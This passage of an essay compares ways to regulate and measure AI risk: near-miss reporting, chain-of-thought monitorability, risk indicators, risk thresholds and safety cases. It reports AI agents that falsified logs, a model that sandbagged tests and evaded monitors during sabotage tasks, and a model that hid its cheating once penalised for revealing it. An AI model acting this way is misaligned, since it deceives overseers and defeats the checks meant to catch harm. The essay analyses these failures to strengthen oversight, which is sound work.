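The reported rate triples although the true rate has fallen by 40%. If a regulator fined the company for the increase, its managers would have a reason to make reporting difficult again.

American aviation counts accidents separately from near misses. Aircraft operators must report accidents, which federal rules define as events involving death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them, and safety officials calculate accident rates per flight hour or per departure. Accidents are hard to hide, so the count doesn't depend much on anyone's willingness to report.

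Pilots and other staff can report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA has no power to punish them and removes their names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within 10 days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. People use the reports to find out what is going wrong, and a rise in reports does not count against an airline.

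The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission relies less on voluntary reports. It requires operators to report specified events and stations its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant. One of its indicators is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, which is most of a year. More than three normally lead to extra inspection, and crossing higher thresholds brings a stronger response. An operator might hesitate to shut down a reactor because doing so would raise the count, but on-site inspectors make such hesitation harder to conceal.

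An AI regulator could copy both arrangements. Companies would have to report serious incidents and the number and kind of runs, and staff would report near misses to a body that could not fine anyone. The Carnegie Endowment group that included Ziosi lists how to triage incident information as one of the choices facing California. Triage would matter more in a system that encouraged near-miss reports, because it would receive many minor ones.

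But AI incidents can be harder to detect than plane crashes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their logs, and someone who steals data may leave no visible damage. Voluntary reports cannot cover events that nobody noticed, so a regulator would also need independent monitoring.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Monitorability is how well a person or another AI system can spot misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. In 2025, researchers including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

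A year later, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's measure of that control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%, according to Forkast. Astra could underperform in tests without being noticed when OpenAI told it to, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

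OpenAI's other alignment tests suggest that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, but the decline in monitorability makes that claim harder to check. Such a decline is mainly a reason to trust other safety figures less.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a common measure that multiplies the share of problem cases a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the problem cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no harmless cases.

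*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a different score. Researchers add a hint to a question, and the score depends on how often the monitor recognises from the reasoning that the hint led to the answer. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that always attributed the answer to the hint would get full marks. R-Judge's main measure has a similar weakness.

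Looped models run the same internal layers several times, which lets them do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says experts were alarmed that OpenAI had used this design in Astra. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

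A standard would need to specify the test, since the published measures capture different things. For example, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) uses an AI system to rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. These ratings are meant to supplement tests with deliberately evasive models, because reasoning that is clear and looks complete may still be misleading.

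Any standard would also give developers a reason to train their models to score well. In research published in 2025, OpenAI penalised a model for revealing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. With enough of this training, the model stopped revealing its plans but kept cheating. Developers can measure monitorability as often as they like, but the result becomes much less useful if they train the model on it.

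### Key risk indicators and required safeguards

A key risk indicator is a measurement used to detect growing danger, such as a model's success rate in hacking tests. In 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI proposed that AI companies pair each indicator with a measurable safeguard, which would have to reach a stated level once the indicator passed its limit. For example, a company whose model solved more than half of a set of difficult hacking tasks might have to show that its monitors caught at least 95% of simulated attacks.

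OpenAI's handling of Astra is partly an example of such a pairing. Because the model reached the "Critical" level in cyber ability, the company strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. It also isolated the model more strictly during development, encrypted saved copies, monitored complete runs, and required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. These precautions are real, but listing them doesn't show how well they have to work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions.

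Pairing the two numbers helps because it requires a stronger defence when ability rises, which neither number does alone. However, as with a capability threshold, the safeguard applies only once the indicator passes its limit, so a deliberately low test score would prevent it from applying.

Statistical checks may catch some of this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for unusual patterns of answers and for shifts from a model's earlier results. Together, the two checks detected 94% to 97% of runs in which the researchers had used a prompt to tell a model to behave more cautiously than usual because it was being tested. A model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch.

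### Quantitative risk thresholds

Some industries set a limit on the risk itself. Aircraft designers in the United States generally have to show that a catastrophic failure would occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators there use a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers check designs against such limits by combining the known failure rates of components with an analysis of how those failures could lead to disaster, because waiting for failures would take too long. By the zero-failure formula used for cars, supporting the aircraft limit with 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophe.

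AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model, so they would have to rely much more on expert judgement. Suppose a disaster requires five steps and experts give each a 10% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The overall chance is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If they raise each estimate to 20%, the overall chance becomes 32 in 100,000. Either set of estimates might seem reasonable, and a company close to a limit would have a strong reason to choose the lower one.

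The estimate can still be useful because experts have to state their assumptions to calculate it, and reviewers can see which assumptions affect the result most. But until the estimates improve, it would be risky to let a company proceed merely because its estimate is slightly below a limit.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, of the kind California requires for automated cars. It can draw on all the measures above. A developer might argue that its model cannot help an untrained person build a weapon, that its safeguards would resist attack for long enough, and that its monitors would catch most of the attacks that got through. A reviewer can then challenge each step. Safety cases suit AI better than a single score because the evidence can differ from one system to another.

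People writing a safety case may start from the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recently completed safety case. A 2009 official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for it had generally assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and treated the work largely as paperwork. They had left about 40% of the hazards they identified open.

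Regulators can reduce this danger by having independent specialists look for reasons a system might be unsafe, and by requiring developers to revise the safety case after an incident or a major change to the model. The specialists would need access to the model and to unfavourable test results, because a developer writing its own safety case can easily leave evidence out.

The table compares these measures on four questions. "Results" here means actual harm or safe operation, as opposed to test performance or predictions.

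| Indicator | Does it measure results? | Is it per unit? | Can outsiders check it? | What happens when it becomes a target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmark scores | No | Yes, per question or task | Yes, if they can test the model | Developers train for the test or make models refuse more |
| Expert time to defeat safeguards | Partly, through simulated attacks | Yes, hours per successful method | Yes, with skilled testers and access | Developers block the testers' usual methods |
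| Serious incident rates | Yes | Yes, if companies publish exposure | Mostly, when the harm is visible | Companies dispute causes or narrow definitions |
| Near-miss rates | Partly | Yes, but reporting varies | Only with access to internal records | Staff report less |
| Monitorability | No | Yes, per test case | Only with access to the full reasoning | Models learn to write harmless-looking reasoning |
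| Key risk indicators with safeguards | Depends on the indicator | Depends on the indicator | Yes, through an audit | Developers keep the indicator below its limit |
| Quantitative risk thresholds | No, they use predictions | Yes, such as per hour or year | They can check the assumptions | Analysts choose favourable estimates |
| Safety cases | Only if they include operating records | No | Yes, with access to the evidence | Authors select evidence that supports approval |
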